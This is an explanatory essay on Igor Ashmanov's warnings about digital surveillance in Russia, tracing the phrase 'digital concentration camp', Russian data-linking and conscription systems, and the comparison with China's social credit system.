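# Igor Ashmanov on the "digital concentration camp" and digital totalitarianism

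## Who Ashmanov is and what "digital concentration camp" means

Igor Ashmanov, born in Moscow in 1962, is a Russian software entrepreneur and a member of the Russian president's human rights council. Since at least 2020 he has warned that officials who track everyone will eventually start judging everyone, and that a person without a smartphone already loses rights. Russians have a polemical phrase for where this might lead, "цифровой концлагерь" ("digital concentration camp"), meaning a society in which digital systems watch everyone and can cut anyone off from ordinary life. The phrase fits Ashmanov's warning closely, but it is unclear whether he uses it himself.

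### Career and council seat

Ashmanov studied mathematics at Moscow State University and began work in the artificial intelligence department of the Dorodnitsyn Computing Centre, a Moscow research institute. In 1987 he joined the team behind ORFO, a Russian spell checker. Most of its developers left for the United States around the time of the 1991 coup attempt, but he stayed and took over the project. IBM licensed ORFO in 1992, and Microsoft chose it in 1994 for the Russian edition of Office. He then co-founded MediaLingua, which made electronic dictionaries, and in 1999 moved to Rambler, then one of Russia's main web portals and search engines. He ran its software research and development and rose to chief operating officer before leaving in May 2001.

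Later that year he founded Ashmanov & Partners, which sells online marketing, mainly search engine optimisation (getting a client's site higher up the results page). Its artificial intelligence subsidiary, Nanosemantics, dates from 2005. He has also headed Kribrum, a company that monitors social media, and lectured at two Russian military academies on big data and information warfare. He is an industry insider who has spent some four decades building or selling software that processes what other people write, including spell checkers, spam filters, search engines and monitoring tools.

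Ashmanov's public platform is the Presidential Council for Civil Society and Human Rights, usually called the Human Rights Council and unrelated to the United Nations body of similar name. It advises the president but cannot bind him. According to The Moscow Times' *Putin Adds War Supporters to Russia's Human Rights Council* (2025), the council dates from 2004 and has around 60 members, and friendlier figures have gradually replaced those the Kremlin found awkward. On 8 December 2025, Vladimir Putin added four members and dropped five, including Roman Romanov, the former head of the closed Gulag History Museum. Ashmanov was not among those dropped, so he presumably kept his seat, though a 2026 document naming him as a member would be better evidence.

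### What the phrase means

*Data linking* means joining records about one person from separate state and company databases under a common identifier, such as a tax number. The combined record is a *digital profile*. *Scoring* turns the profile into a number or category that ranks the person, for example by credit risk or trustworthiness. An *algorithmic decision* is a decision about a person that software makes, including one that an official adopts without real review. The usual example is China's *social credit system*, a collection of blacklists, credit records and local schemes meant to reward compliance and punish breaches.

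The word "camp" implies exclusion as well as surveillance. A city full of cameras becomes a camp, in the sense of the phrase, once the same systems can also refuse someone a train ticket or a payment. Many people who use the phrase don't separate the two, and so treat evidence of surveillance as evidence of exclusion.

### The religious fear behind it

The fear is much older than the smartphone, and much of it came to Russia from American Protestants. Korolev (2026), in *‘Computer-Hitler’ Makes a Bid for Power*, an essay for the cryptocurrency news site ForkLog, starts with John Nelson Darby, a nineteenth-century Anglo-Irish clergyman. Darby calculated that a seven-year Great Tribulation would precede the Second Coming, and that about halfway through it the Antichrist would set up a worldwide dictatorship. Later writers in the same tradition concluded that information technology would let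 one ruler control everybody. The American sociologist Michael Barkun, whom Korolev draws on, wrote that for some of them the Antichrist and the computer "became virtually interchangeable".

Igor Kuziner, a scholar of religion whom Korolev interviewed, dates the religious turn in the fear of machines to the second half of the twentieth century. He mentions two causes that scholars of conspiracy theories give: the atomic bomb, and machines so complex that ordinary people could no longer see how they worked. In the 1960s and 1970s, he says, few people expected to have a computer at home, and they feared the computers in government offices. Radical Protestants in the United States came to believe that the government was taking control of finance so that it could run the economy and all of human life through computers. Apart from its references to the Antichrist, this belief is recognisably a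 fear of linked data. The oil crisis, which raised prices across the economy, contributed to it.

The version that spread furthest began as fiction. In 1972 the American preacher David Wilkerson promoted a film about the end times with a mock newspaper. One article, attributed to an invented official, described a three-storey supercomputer in Brussels, called the Beast, that would give every person on earth a number for buying and selling. A laser would etch the number invisibly on the forehead or hand. Wilkerson did not hide that he had made it up, but within months other evangelicals were printing it as fact. Mary Stewart Relfe repeated it in a 1981 book about electronic payments, and by 1983 a monk on Mount Athos had put it into a pamphlet for Greek readers. It reached Russia through samizdat, the underground copying of texts in the Soviet Union, which circulated it among the Old Believers,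 who broke with the official Orthodox Church in the seventeenth century. In 1993 the press of Russia's most famous monastery published it in a bestseller.

In Russia, people who believed the story campaigned against the taxpayer identification number. Sergius, a monk who became one of the movement's leaders, preached that everyone's number contained three sixes and that anyone who consented to the processing of personal data was sending it to the Beast in Brussels. Similar campaigns followed against new passports and, during the Covid pandemic, against vaccines that would supposedly "chip" people. According to Korolev, the believers feared that they would stop being people with baptismal names and become numbers in the Antichrist's "vast electronic concentration camp".

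The term is still used in this religious sense. The Union of Orthodox Journalists' *Digital concentration camp*, written for International Data Protection Day, laments that the living soul is becoming a "digitized inventory number" and predicts that the New World Order will swallow humanity.

Korolev does not mention Ashmanov, whose recorded remarks of 2020 appeal to rights and law, not to prophecy. But the term's apocalyptic origins make even a sober version of the argument easy for opponents to dismiss. *Фальсифицированная реальность* (Голышко, 2023), published in a Russian telecoms trade journal, lists the digital concentration camp among "dubious concepts" in its opening lines. Kuziner makes a more substantial objection. He argues that the conspiracists treat a single worldwide digital order as inevitable, when the world may equally be breaking up into separate national systems. This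 seriously weakens the story of the Beast, but it is a much weaker objection to a warning about what one government could do with its own databases, since a closed national system might even make abuse by that government easier.

### Who else uses it, and the terms next to it

Outside the churches, the phrase no longer has a fixed target. Lenta.ru's *Малофеев предупредил о риске технофашизма и цифрового концлагеря* (2026) reported that in August 2026 Konstantin Malofeev, the monarchist founder of the conservative Orthodox media group Tsargrad, warned that a "digital concentration camp" lies behind Silicon Valley's promises that artificial intelligence will save the planet. A few months earlier, Mikhail Matveev, a deputy in the State Duma, the lower house of Russia's parliament, had used the phrase against his own government. UNITED24 Media's *Kremlin Tightens Internet Grip, Drawing “Digital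 Concentration Camp” Criticism at Home* (2026), from a Ukrainian state-backed outlet relaying The Moscow Times, reported that he called the internet blocks and the crackdown on VPNs (tools for getting round them) "hysteria" that serves to build such a camp. Lawyers critical of the state used the same words in October 2025 in The Insider's *Russia is building a “digital concentration camp,” lawyers say*, after the country's first criminal case over the illegal transfer of phone numbers. Because these speakers can all use the phrase without agreeing on who is building the camp, it reveals little about a person's politics.

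Opponents of the Kremlin more often say "digital gulag" or "cyber gulag", after the Soviet labour camps, and they blame the Russian state specifically. Gozman (2023), in *Why we shouldn't be surprised by Russia's 'digital draft notices'*, applied the term to the law that introduced electronic call-up notices, which he saw as entirely in character for that state. In *Russia's New Conscription Law Brings the Digital Gulag Much, Much Closer*, the political analyst Tatiana Stanovaya uses the term more precisely to mean control over each individual's access to rights, which is the "shutting out" half of the camp. The Christian Science Monitor's *'The Digital Gulag'*, a May 2023 Associated Press report, covers the watching half. It describes how police detained the activist Yekaterina Maksimova five times in a year after facial recognition cameras in the Moscow metro picked her out. The officers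 often seemed not to know why the cameras had "reacted" to her, and let her go after a few hours. This is very close to an algorithmic decision in the sense above, because the officers acted on an alert they couldn't explain.

Some critics of Russian surveillance don't accept that Russia has a digital gulag. An essay from IWM, the Institute for Human Sciences in Vienna, reserves the term for a state that controls every part of life through cameras, the internet and social credit, with China as the model. It calls Russia "cyberpunk" instead, because so much of the data the state collects leaks onto a black market that the state has no monopoly on it. Journalists have bought records there to find out who tried to poison the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, and companies and criminals buy data there too. The investigative journalist Andrey Zakharov uses both terms in the title of his book on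 the Kremlin's system. In Veridica's *The Surveillance State*, he explains that the system runs above all on fear and that its weakness is part of its design. The distinction matters for Ashmanov's case because a state whose databases leak poses a different kind of danger from one that keeps control of its data.

Two related terms differ from "digital concentration camp". *Digital totalitarianism* is rule that uses data and algorithms to reach into every part of life and leaves no private sphere. It describes how a government rules, while "digital concentration camp" describes what it is like to live under that rule. It is also a larger claim, since a government could use computers to shut people out of services and still leave much of their private life alone. *Surveillance capitalism*, a term the American scholar Shoshana Zuboff made famous, describes companies that record what people do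 in order to predict it, then sell the predictions. They can do this without wanting anyone to obey. Ashmanov's complaints concern both governments and companies, as his remarks about schools show.

### What Ashmanov himself has said, and where

His two clearest dated statements come from the autumn of 2020, and the phrase is in neither of them.

In September of that year, the Human Rights Council held an online round table at the Moscow press centre of TASS, the state news agency. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Russia* (2020) excerpts an account of it dated 27 September. The council's head, Valery Fadeyev, listed the dangers of digitalisation, from online bullying to surveillance and censorship by commercial companies. Ashmanov asked for legal protection of a person's digital identity, which he described as "essentially the right to stop using digital technology as such". "Without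 a smartphone," he said, "we literally become stripped of our rights." He also criticised an experiment in Perm schools, where commercial companies had installed cameras and tracking systems. He considered the aim of preventing school shootings a pretext, and argued that children need personal space and that such measures "violate a whole list of human rights".

A month later he spoke at a council conference on human rights during the pandemic, which covered, among other things, the wave of complaints from Muscovites about quarantine monitoring and wrongful fines. BEARR Trust's *Russia* (2020), a British charity's translation of a Russian news report of 29 October, calls him an "HRC expert". He said that government bodies were "enthusiastically digitalising everything and everyone" and that total digitalisation had many "evangelists" among officials. He warned that tracking people would lead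 to ways of judging them, in effect "social ratings", and that the country could end up in a "hellish dystopia".

That amounts to a digital concentration camp under another name. No dated quotation of Ashmanov using "цифровой концлагерь" has been found, so there is no earliest use to report, and it is unclear whether he would adopt the phrase, qualify it or only tolerate it from an interviewer. This is weak evidence that he avoids it, because both statements are in English and he may well have used it elsewhere in Russian. But "hellish dystopia" would be a strange translation of it, and until a quotation is found, the phrase is best treated as other people's name for what he fears.

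His part in the council's dealings with Putin is less clear. The council met the president by video link on 10 December 2020, but TASS announced the meeting beforehand, so its announcement does not show whether Ashmanov spoke. The council's work did lead to a presidential assignment. In a list the Kremlin published on 1 February 2021, Putin told the government to consider, by 1 August, a draft concept for protecting human rights in the digital space. TASS (2021) reported that the council would put its draft up for discussion in March and April, and that the concept might lead to a Digital Code. Ashmanov had called for such a code in October, so his influence is plausible, but TASS does not name him. The council also expected the concept to strengthen Russia's "digital sovereignty", an aim somewhat in tension with protecting citizens from the state.

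His second worry about phones is more about foreign attack than domestic control. In an undated remark quoted by Invest in Regions, he said that an attacker could shut down almost all the phones in the country in a day, so both the state and its citizens needed "digital hygiene". The two worries are connected, because if people lose their rights without a smartphone, a ministry or an enemy could take those rights away by switching the phones off.

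The most recent entry is a two-part interview with a Russian news site from July 2026. According to the headline of the first part, Накануне.RU's *Игорь Ашманов* (2026), he says the authorities are wrong to tackle social problems with technical means. According to its summary, personal data is leaking en masse and nobody is held responsible. The second part, Накануне.RU's *Ашманов* (2026), covers internet blocking, VPNs, deepfakes and digitalisation. Editors write headlines and summaries, so these show what he was discussing that summer but can't be treated as his own words. Still, mass leaks with nobody held responsible sound more like the cyberpunk of the Vienna essay than a camp with a single guard.

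## The argument from linked data to total control

Ashmanov's warnings of 2020 move from cameras and tracking to dystopia in a sentence or two and leave most of the reasoning unstated. With the missing steps filled in, the argument has six premises:

1. State bodies and companies link their databases. *Reconstruction.*
2. Linking produces a digital profile of each person. *Reconstruction.*
3. Profiles invite scoring. *Partly his: in October 2020 he warned that tracking people would lead to "social ratings".*
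4. Algorithms decide on the basis of the score, and nobody answers for the errors. *Reconstruction. The July 2026 summary in Накануне.RU is an editor's and concerns only leaks.*
5. People cannot opt out. *His: in September 2020 he described people without a smartphone as "stripped" of their rights.*
6. Those who run the systems gain power over everyone else. *Reconstruction.*

The argument can still hold if one of its steps fails. For example, an official who can look up anyone's bank records and movements already has something to threaten them with, even if software never gives them a score. The claim about opting out differs from the rest because a real right to refuse would let people leave the process at any stage.

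### The Perm schools

Ashmanov's one concrete case is the camera experiment in the schools of Perm, a city near the Urals. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre recorded that he raised it as an ethical problem of mass personal data collection. The case best supports the claim about opting out, because children have to go to school and can't refuse whatever the school installs. It also gives some support to the claim about power, since private firms could see children's movements inside a public institution. It is only weak evidence about linking, because he did not describe anyone joining the school data to police or medical records, and it is no evidence about scoring or automated decisions.

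That summer, Free Russia Forum's *Russia to Install ‘Orwell’ Facial Recognition Tech in Every School* (2020), which relays a story from the business daily Vedomosti, described a much larger scheme to put cameras in more than 43,000 schools. The platform, named Orwell, came from the state technology firm Rusnano, with face recognition by NTechLab, part of the state conglomerate Rostec. The contracts totalled 2 billion roubles, or under 50,000 roubles (about $600) per school, which is enough for a camera or two at the entrance but hardly enough to track every child around the building.

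The government has also considered a state-run biometric entry system for schools. According to Meduza's *Russia’s biometric school security plan promises safety but risks students’ personal data*, the reasoning is that an intruder can use a lost or stolen pass card, while a face scan is harder to fool. That is a real safety reason, and it counts against Ashmanov's view of safety as a pretext. But it does not by itself justify tracking children, because a school can check faces at the door without recording where each child goes next.

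### Linking records and building the profile

Russian agencies already link records in a technical sense. ateo.digital's *Government databases*, a blog explainer, describes how software can match a person's records using mainly two numbers, the pension insurance number and the same taxpayer number that monks once preached against. The records come from the tax service, the pension fund, several ministries, universities, banks and phone companies. The matching runs through Gosuslugi, the state services portal, and the login system behind it.

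A 2020 law added a population register in which the tax service keeps a master record of each resident's identity. Other agencies rely on this register, so one wrong entry can spread, although nobody loses a flat or a bank account directly through the register. Kildeev (2021) warned in *Правовые основы формирования баз данных о населении в России и за рубежом* that automatic processing of population data creates additional threats to privacy.

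Ruvinsky (2022), a legal scholar at a branch of Russia's presidential academy for civil servants, explains in *Замыкание в «цифровой контур»* what linking data changes besides convenience. Information about a person used to sit in archives and local databases, and an official had to decide whether to release it each time someone wanted it. Now software can query it all at once and make some or all of the resulting decision. Ruvinsky calls the outcome a "digital contour", an environment in which people deal with the state and each other through programs that record and steer their behaviour. His premises closely match the first four above. He reached them while working at a state institution and on a state research grant, so they are hard to dismiss as opposition rhetoric.

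Companies are part of this too. In December 2025, deputy digital development minister Bella Cherkesova described a plan to give every internet user a single tracking number to follow them across websites and apps. bne IntelliNews' *Russia plans to track every click as Kremlin pushes internet ID scheme* (2025) reported that the government intends to tie the number to a mobile phone and only then remove the person's identity. Removing the identity offers weak protection if anyone keeps the table that matches tracking numbers to phones.

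The state-backed messenger MAX already gathers much of this data in one place. The digital security lab InterSecLab monitored the app's traffic from real accounts for nine weeks and compared it with the code. Meduza's *Russia’s state-backed messaging app Max can secretly change how it surveils* (2026) summarises the findings. MAX has no end-to-end encryption, so its developer, the social media company VK, can read messages. Every time it launches, the app sends VK the user's internet address, mobile carrier and VPN status. It also uploads the whole address book unencrypted, including the numbers of people who never joined MAX.

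In November 2026 the government drafted a decree to connect MAX to the state system that monitors mobile operators. According to CNews's *Мессенджер «Макс» подключат к госсистеме, контролирующей сотовые номера и мобильных операторов* (2026), the messenger could make around 1,500 free queries a minute, or about two million a day, to find accounts on dead or disconnected numbers that fraudsters might use. The data would flow from the state to the company. This would not by itself give officials access to anyone's messages, but it would make it harder to keep an account that isn't linked to a live, registered SIM card.

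The most complete profile covers foreigners. Torocheshnikova (2026), in Radio Liberty's *Тест на мигрантах*, reported that the "digital profile of a foreign national" had been fully running since 30 June. Memorial's *Digital Profile of a Foreign National* presents a study of the system by the independent analyst Konstantin Troitskiy. The interior ministry operates it and the FSB, the security service, oversees it. Banks, hotels, carriers, phone companies and employers must supply data. According to Troitskiy, the state can use the system to see a migrant's location, travel, communications, finances, online purchases, health information and circle of contacts. If he is right, the first two premises are true of migrants in Russia today. Troitskiy also believes that the state is testing these methods on migrants before applying them to everyone. This claim about intentions is harder to establish,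 although the same programme includes a profile for citizens.

Defenders of linking data reply that it gets people what they are owed faster. Kakokho (2023), in *Правовые основы единого цифрового профиля гражданина*, describes the single citizen profile as a way to simplify dealings with the state considerably. INFOX.ru's *Более 350 тысяч россиян получили освобождение от призыва благодаря автоматизации* (2026) reported that automation had helped more than 350,000 people obtain a deferral or avoid call-up, a significant benefit for young men in wartime. But to defer a student, a draft office needs only one answer from his university, not information about his purchases or friends. The benefits therefore justify a common identifier and narrow queries between agencies, which concedes the first premise, but they don't justify the standing profile in the second.

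Another objection is that the databases are incomplete and only partly joined. ateo.digital's *Digital Gulag* describes components that develop separately, with growing exchange between them. Москва 24's *В России могут разрешить передавать комиссариатам информацию о призывниках* (2026) reported that in August 2026 the Defence Ministry was still drafting an order on passing information about conscripts to draft offices. This is good evidence against an all-seeing state, but it is much less reassuring to someone whose own record is wrong, because a man whose medical exemption is missing from the register gets called up.

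### From profile to score

Ruvinsky argues that profiles lead to scores because data about millions of people has little value until someone uses it to predict what they will do. Prediction lets the state rank people, and ranking lets it run what he describes as a policy of admissions and restrictions. In this "graduated society", as he calls it, what a person may do depends more on their reputation in the databases than on rights the law gives equally to all.

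In Russia, such rating has gone furthest with businesses. Ruvinsky cites a December 2021 law that classifies banks' business clients by their risk of making suspicious transactions, and a proposed reputation rating for firms that bid for state contracts. Memorial describes neural networks that rate foreigners' presumed "trustworthiness" before any offence. There is much less evidence about Russian citizens. Banks score borrowers, as they do in most countries, but a general rating of citizens remains a forecast, which is how Ashmanov presented it.

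He may also have picked the less necessary step to worry about, the scoring of citizens. Ruvinsky quotes the French philosopher Gilles Deleuze, who in the early 1990s imagined a city where an electronic card opens every door but may stop working on a given day. Controlling such a door takes only a yes or a no, not a score. The conscription register, the harshest system that Russian citizens now face, works this way, by assigning a man a status and restricting him because of it. Citizens can therefore be excluded even if nobody rates them.

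### Decisions that nobody answers for

An electronic summons counts as served seven days after it appears in the conscription register, even if the man never opens it, according to Южный федеральный's *В России заработал реестр повесток* (2026). Under the 2023 law behind the register, he then can't leave Russia. If he doesn't report for twenty days, he can also lose the right to drive, take out a loan or register property. Галустян (2026), in *С 1 октября стартует осенний призыв*, reports that the restrictions are in force and that draft boards now work all year round. The military runs the register, which uses data from the tax service and employers. The restrictions are meant to make him report to the draft office, and he can recover his rights by doing so. But a man who was in hospital or had no phone signal could first learn of the ban at the border, without any official having asked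 why he didn't report.

Memorial describes a harsher system for migrants, a registry of "controlled persons". The software can itself block their bank accounts without a court decision, start checks on them and begin the expulsion process. This is the clearest Russian case of a fully algorithmic decision, and the people it affects have few ways to complain.

Facial recognition in Moscow differs in that a police officer still makes the arrest. ateo.digital's *Face recognition in Russia* puts the number of connected cameras at about 220,000. Police use them to look for wanted people in real time and to search footage of rallies afterwards. One Sunday morning in April 2021, officers came to the dormitory room of a student, Artem Pugachev, and took him to a station without explaining the grounds. He spent two days in detention, according to OVD-Info's *How the Russian state uses cameras against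 protesters* (2022). By August 2023 OVD-Info, which tracks political persecution, knew of at least 595 uses of the technology against dissenters. OVD-Info's *The stalker state* (2023) reports that 141 of these were "preventive" detentions, made before the person had done anything. But when an officer can't say what a match is based on, as in Yekaterina Maksimova's detentions in the metro, the decision is human only in form.

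Law could limit these systems, but in Russia it mostly hasn't. Some Russian data law is severe. A statute of November 2024 makes it a crime to run a website or program designed for storing and passing on unlawfully obtained personal data (Kremlin, 2024). But it targets traffickers in stolen records and does little about a ministry that links records lawfully. Mochalov (2021), in *Цифровой профиль*, found that the rules on digital profiles fail the test of legal certainty and leave room for both the state and private firms to intrude. Human Rights Watch (2021), in *Russia*, described cameras spreading without regulation or oversight, despite reports of misidentification. Two years later OVD-Info and Roskomsvoboda (2023), in *Human Rights and New Technology in Russia*, still found no standards for applying such technology. The European Court of Human Rights condemned the police use of facial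 recognition against a dissident in July 2023, but Russia had left the human rights convention the year before, so the court can no longer limit these systems there.

Errors also matter more than an accuracy figure suggests. Suppose, in an invented example that is not Ashmanov's, that a system screens 100 million adults for a trait that 1 in 1,000 of them has, such as an intention to evade the draft. It catches 90% of those who have the trait and wrongly flags only 1% of those who don't.

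| | Number of people | Flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
| Have the trait | 100,000 | 90,000 |
| Do not have it | 99,900,000 | 999,000 |
| Total | 100,000,000 | 1,089,000 |

Of the 1,089,000 people flagged, 90,000 have the trait, or about 8%. The other 92% have done nothing wrong and don't intend to. Most of the flags are wrong because the trait is rare, and 1% of a very large group is far more people than 90% of a small one. Even if engineers cut the false-flag rate from 1% to 0.1%, slightly more than half of the flags would still be wrong. If each flag automatically blocks a bank account, roughly a million innocent people lose access to their money so that the state can reach 90,000.

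### Why people can't leave

Ashmanov's premise has held up well. In 2020 his remark about the smartphone described a growing inconvenience. The seven-day rule has since made it close to a legal fact, because a summons now legally counts as delivered even if a man ignores the portal. If he stays offline, he remains in the system without knowing what it has done.

MAX shows a second way that refusal fails. The details of someone who never installs it can still end up on VK's servers through a friend's address book. InterSecLab found that the app stops sending messages when it detects a VPN, so users have to choose between privacy and being able to send messages. Users who know how can get round this by running the VPN on a home router. Meduza's report carries a news photograph from July 2026 of someone buying petrol with a QR code in the app. The photograph doesn't prove that the driver had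 no other way to pay, but it suggests how a messenger can become something people need for ordinary errands.

Krainov (2026), a philosopher at a Saratov university, argues in *Цифровой контроль и проблема свободы в информационном обществе* that people in a digital society can hardly do anything without registering in many connected services, above all where money or the state is involved. Still, the claim that nobody can opt out is too strong, since plenty of older Russians manage with cash and paper. They face growing disadvantages for doing so, however, and men of draft age can already no longer opt out.

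### Total control or arbitrary power

Krainov places this dependence at the initial level, the lowest of three levels of digital control, where companies and services collect the traces people leave online. At the basic level, cameras and biometric systems monitor physical space. At the total level, machines continuously assess behaviour and reward or punish it. He calls total control a hypothetical model, though he thinks China has begun to build it. On his scale, Russia in 2026 is well into the basic level, and the migrant profile approaches the total level.

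However, the scale is flawed because it ranks systems by how much they monitor people, with little regard for what they can take away. The conscription register monitors hardly anyone but can stop a man from leaving the country, while a shop's loyalty scheme may record his whole diet and use it only to send him coupons.

A sceptic can also object that the capacity to control people is not the same as control. Even if OVD-Info's 595 cases are a large undercount, they are very few for a country of over 140 million, and most people who walk past a Moscow camera never hear from the police. But this capacity can affect people even when it is rarely used. InterSecLab found that VK can switch on features for a single account, including the decoding of voice messages on its servers, without updating the app or changing anything the user sees. Since nobody can tell whether their own account is affected,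 a cautious person will write as if it were. The number of cameras doesn't show how many people actually censor themselves for this reason.

It is also unclear who holds the power. Ashmanov's premise, as reconstructed, gives it to those who run the systems, but the black market in leaked records gives some of it to anyone who can pay. *Биометрию не вернуть* (Tolstikova 2026) reports that Russia's human rights commissioner, Yana Lantratova, pointed out in September 2026 that a person can replace a password or a bank card after a leak, but often can't take back biometrics, a medical history or passport details. Her point applies directly to the state biometric system, which connects to Gosuslugi and which banks and other services can use to confirm who someone is. A fraudster might be able to use stolen facial data for decades, so people in the database are no safer when the state loses its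 monopoly on this power.

The invented screening system helps to separate total control from arbitrary power. Control works through incentives, since people obey the state to stay out of trouble. Someone with the trait has a 90% chance of being flagged, and someone without it has a 1% chance. If the trait is a matter of choice, such as going to protests, obedience cuts the risk ninetyfold, which is a strong reason to obey. The system can therefore control behaviour quite effectively even though 92% of its flags are wrong. But it is arbitrary for the million people it flags wrongly, who obeyed and lost their accounts anyway. Unless an official has to review their cases, they have nobody to argue with. The system is thus both controlling and arbitrary, but "total" describes neither very well, since it also misses 10,000 of the people it was built to find.

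Human review would not be very expensive. At an hour per flag, about 640 full-time officials could check all 1,089,000 cases in a year. A state that can afford 220,000 cameras in one city can afford those officials, so leaving humans out of the decision would be a policy choice, and someone could be held accountable for it.

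## The comparison with China's social credit system

Dated statements by Ashmanov about China's social credit system are hard to find. The nearest is his October 2020 warning about "social ratings", in the BEARR Trust translation. Russians often use that term for the Chinese system, as Grafov (2020) did in the title of *Система социального рейтинга в КНР*, so Ashmanov's audience probably thought of China. But he said Russian officials would arrive at such ratings by themselves, so the remark is more a warning about Russia than a claim that Moscow is copying Beijing. This one remark doesn't show whether he thinks such a system suits China, or whether his view has changed. He may say more in *Цифровая гигиена* ("Digital Hygiene"), his 2021 book with the software entrepreneur Natalya Kasperskaya, which Osipov (2022) reviewed in a sociology journal.

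The comparison matters to his argument anyway, because China is where most people look for proof that a state can rate its citizens.

### What the system consists of

The best-known part of the system is a court blacklist. Since 2013 the Supreme People's Court has published the names of people who, in a judge's view, could obey a judgment but refuse to. Until they comply, they can't buy plane or high-speed rail tickets, stay in expensive hotels or send their children to costly private schools. Chandler (2019), in *How China’s Surveillance State Reflects ‘Black Mirror’*, put the number of people listed at more than 13 million. One was David Kong, whose publishing venture collapsed in 2015 and left him with about $240,000 of debt he failed to repay. His case suggests that the courts also list people who can't pay. The court reported about 2.5 million new entries in 2024, 23% fewer than in 2023.

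Regulators keep lists of their own, mostly of companies that evade tax, sell unsafe food or don't pay their workers. These routine lists make up most of the system but get little attention abroad. Temichev (2025), an economist at Moscow State University, treats the rating of companies as a tool of economic security in *Корпоративный кредитный социальный рейтинг как инструмент обеспечения экономической безопасности государства*.

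Cities have run pilot schemes that give residents points. Private firms also issue scores, most famously Sesame Credit, which an affiliate of the online retailer Alibaba launched in 2015. Sesame Credit combines a loyalty scheme with a credit check, and customers can decline it. Scores run from 350 to 950, and a high score lets a customer rent things without a deposit. *Sincerity Systems* (Greenfield, 2019) reproduces a picture of one user's score, 773, in a financial app.

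China's police surveillance and internet censorship are separate from its social credit system. *The Road to Digital Unfreedom*, an essay in the Journal of Democracy, lists cameras with facial recognition, software that identifies speakers on phone calls and a sweeping programme of DNA collection before turning to social credit as a further project. Platforms delete posts and the state blocks foreign sites whether or not anyone has a credit record. Many accounts of "social credit" treat all of this as one system, which makes social credit look far more capable than it is.

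### Rongcheng's thousand points

Rongcheng, a coastal city in Shandong province, ran the pilot that foreign reporters visited most. In the 2010s, the city gave every adult resident 1,000 points and a grade, and residents could not opt out.

| Grade | Points |
|---|---:|
| AAA | 1,050 or more |
| AA | 1,030–1,049 |
| A | 960–1,029 |
| B | 850–959 |
| C | 600–849 |
| D | below 600 |

A traffic ticket took five points off a resident's score. A city-level award, such as one for heroism, added 30, and winning a national sports or cultural competition added 40. Drunk drivers dropped straight to a C rating. Residents rated AAA could hire public bicycles without a deposit, got about $50 off their winter heating bill and received better terms on bank loans. Those rated C or D faced closer supervision and lost access to some benefits.

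The rules described so far are petty but fairly harmless. A new resident needed nine traffic tickets to drop from A to B (1,000 − 45 = 955), and a single city award was enough to reach AA. But the 2016 rules also deducted 50 points for spreading "harmful information" online, so one post could lose a resident more points than nine tickets. One resident lost 950 points in three weeks for repeatedly circulating letters about a medical dispute. That equals nineteen 50-point deductions and would leave someone who started with 1,000 points with only 50. In this case a local government used a score to punish someone for complaining, which is what Ashmanov's term "social ratings" brings to mind.

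In July 2019 the National Development and Reform Commission, the central government's planning agency that coordinates social credit, announced that cities could use personal scores for rewards but not for punishment. Rongcheng later rewrote its rules to make participation voluntary and limit the score to rewards.

### Three tests of the comparison

China has no single national score for each citizen. The government's 2014 plan for the system didn't call for one, and the central authorities mainly collect records and blacklists. The idea of a universal score seems to have started with a misreading. *The truth about China's social credit system*, a transcript posted on the forum Tildes, quotes the American Civil Liberties Union's October 2015 warning that everyone in China would get a score between 350 and 950. That is Sesame Credit's range, so the ACLU had apparently mistaken one company's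 product for a state plan. A year later The Economist ran the headline "China Invents the Digital Totalitarian State", which *The Global Age of Algorithm*, an article in the Made in China Journal, counts among the most hyperbolic coverage.

The story is still repeated despite the corrections. The Ukrainian television channel 2+2's *Китай, де за вами стежать навіть сміттєві баки* (2026) describes one gigantic database that rates every citizen around the clock and deducts points for jaywalking, long gaming sessions and careless comments. Research has moved away from this account. The subtitle of Szwajnoch's doctoral thesis *Beyond Trust and Authoritarian Surveillance* (2025) places the system "Within China's Fragmented Bureaucracy", and a fragmented bureaucracy is unlikely to produce a single score for each of 1.4 billion people.

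Grafov wrote in 2020 that the system could record improper conduct and sanction it automatically, and he expected it to be fully running by 2020 or 2021. He was partly right. A judge decides who goes on the court list, and officials wrote Rongcheng's tariff of points by hand, but enforcement is automatic. The ticketing software rejects a listed person's identity number, and nobody at the station can make an exception. In *Влияние цифровых технологий на современное общество*, Klimovich (2020) objected that the sanctions bypass the courts and that algorithms sort people into good and bad lists. The first objection is wrong about the court blacklist, which starts with a judgment, but it is reasonable for the regulators' lists, because a company that offends one agency can lose favourable treatment from several others without a new hearing.

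IANS's *AI could turn China's social rating system into surveillance tool, scholar warns* (2026) reported in November on a study by a Chinese legal scholar, who thinks that adding artificial intelligence to the social credit system would greatly improve the government's ability to monitor and assess citizens and might lead to large-scale surveillance. The scholar is warning of a risk, so the study is poor evidence that algorithms already run the system.

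The Chinese government has been tightening the rules on penalties. Agencies need a basis in law or central policy for each blacklist, and guidelines that the Communist Party and the government issued in March 2025 kept that limit while extending the system to every kind of organisation, including state bodies. A plan of June 2025 sorts records of misconduct into minor, ordinary and serious. Officials should normally not publish minor records. They publish ordinary ones for three months to a year and serious ones for one to three years. Detailed rules on clearing a record took effect on 1 April 2026. An entry that expires is much more like penalty points on a driving licence than a lifelong rating. But "central policy" is a loose limit, because the party writes the policy and no outside court can hold it to its own rules.

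The comparison holds up best on data linking. ChinaFile's *Is Big Data Increasing Beijing's Capacity for Control?* (2016) noted that the government was urging companies and state bodies to share data. The Supreme People's Court had already begun sharing its blacklist with Sesame Credit, a private scoring service, so an unpaid judgment could lower a person's score there. Ministries now pool records on a national platform, which also passes information to banks to help them decide on loans to small firms. Much of the linked data, however, concerns businesses.

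### Control without a score

Someone defending Ashmanov can accept all of this and reply that the missing score doesn't matter, since a state can shut people out without one, as Russia's conscription register does. Weber's *Data-Centric Authoritarianism* (2025), a report for the National Endowment for Democracy, describes the Chinese Communist Party as gathering public and private data and applying artificial intelligence to it. Yu and Creemers, in *Automating Governance and Data-Driven Scoring in China*, treat scoring as one practice alongside tracking, sorting and categorising people. On this view, critics who debunk the score have refuted only the weakest part of the case.

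The best evidence for the reply comes from Zhengzhou in June 2022, when depositors were travelling there to protest after several rural banks froze their savings. Their Covid health codes, which everyone had to show to use transport or enter buildings, turned red. An official investigation found that local officials had arranged this for 1,317 depositors. The officials didn't use ratings or the social credit system. They needed only a list of names and control of an app that nobody could do without. This is very close to what Ashmanov described when he talked about people losing their rights without a smartphone.

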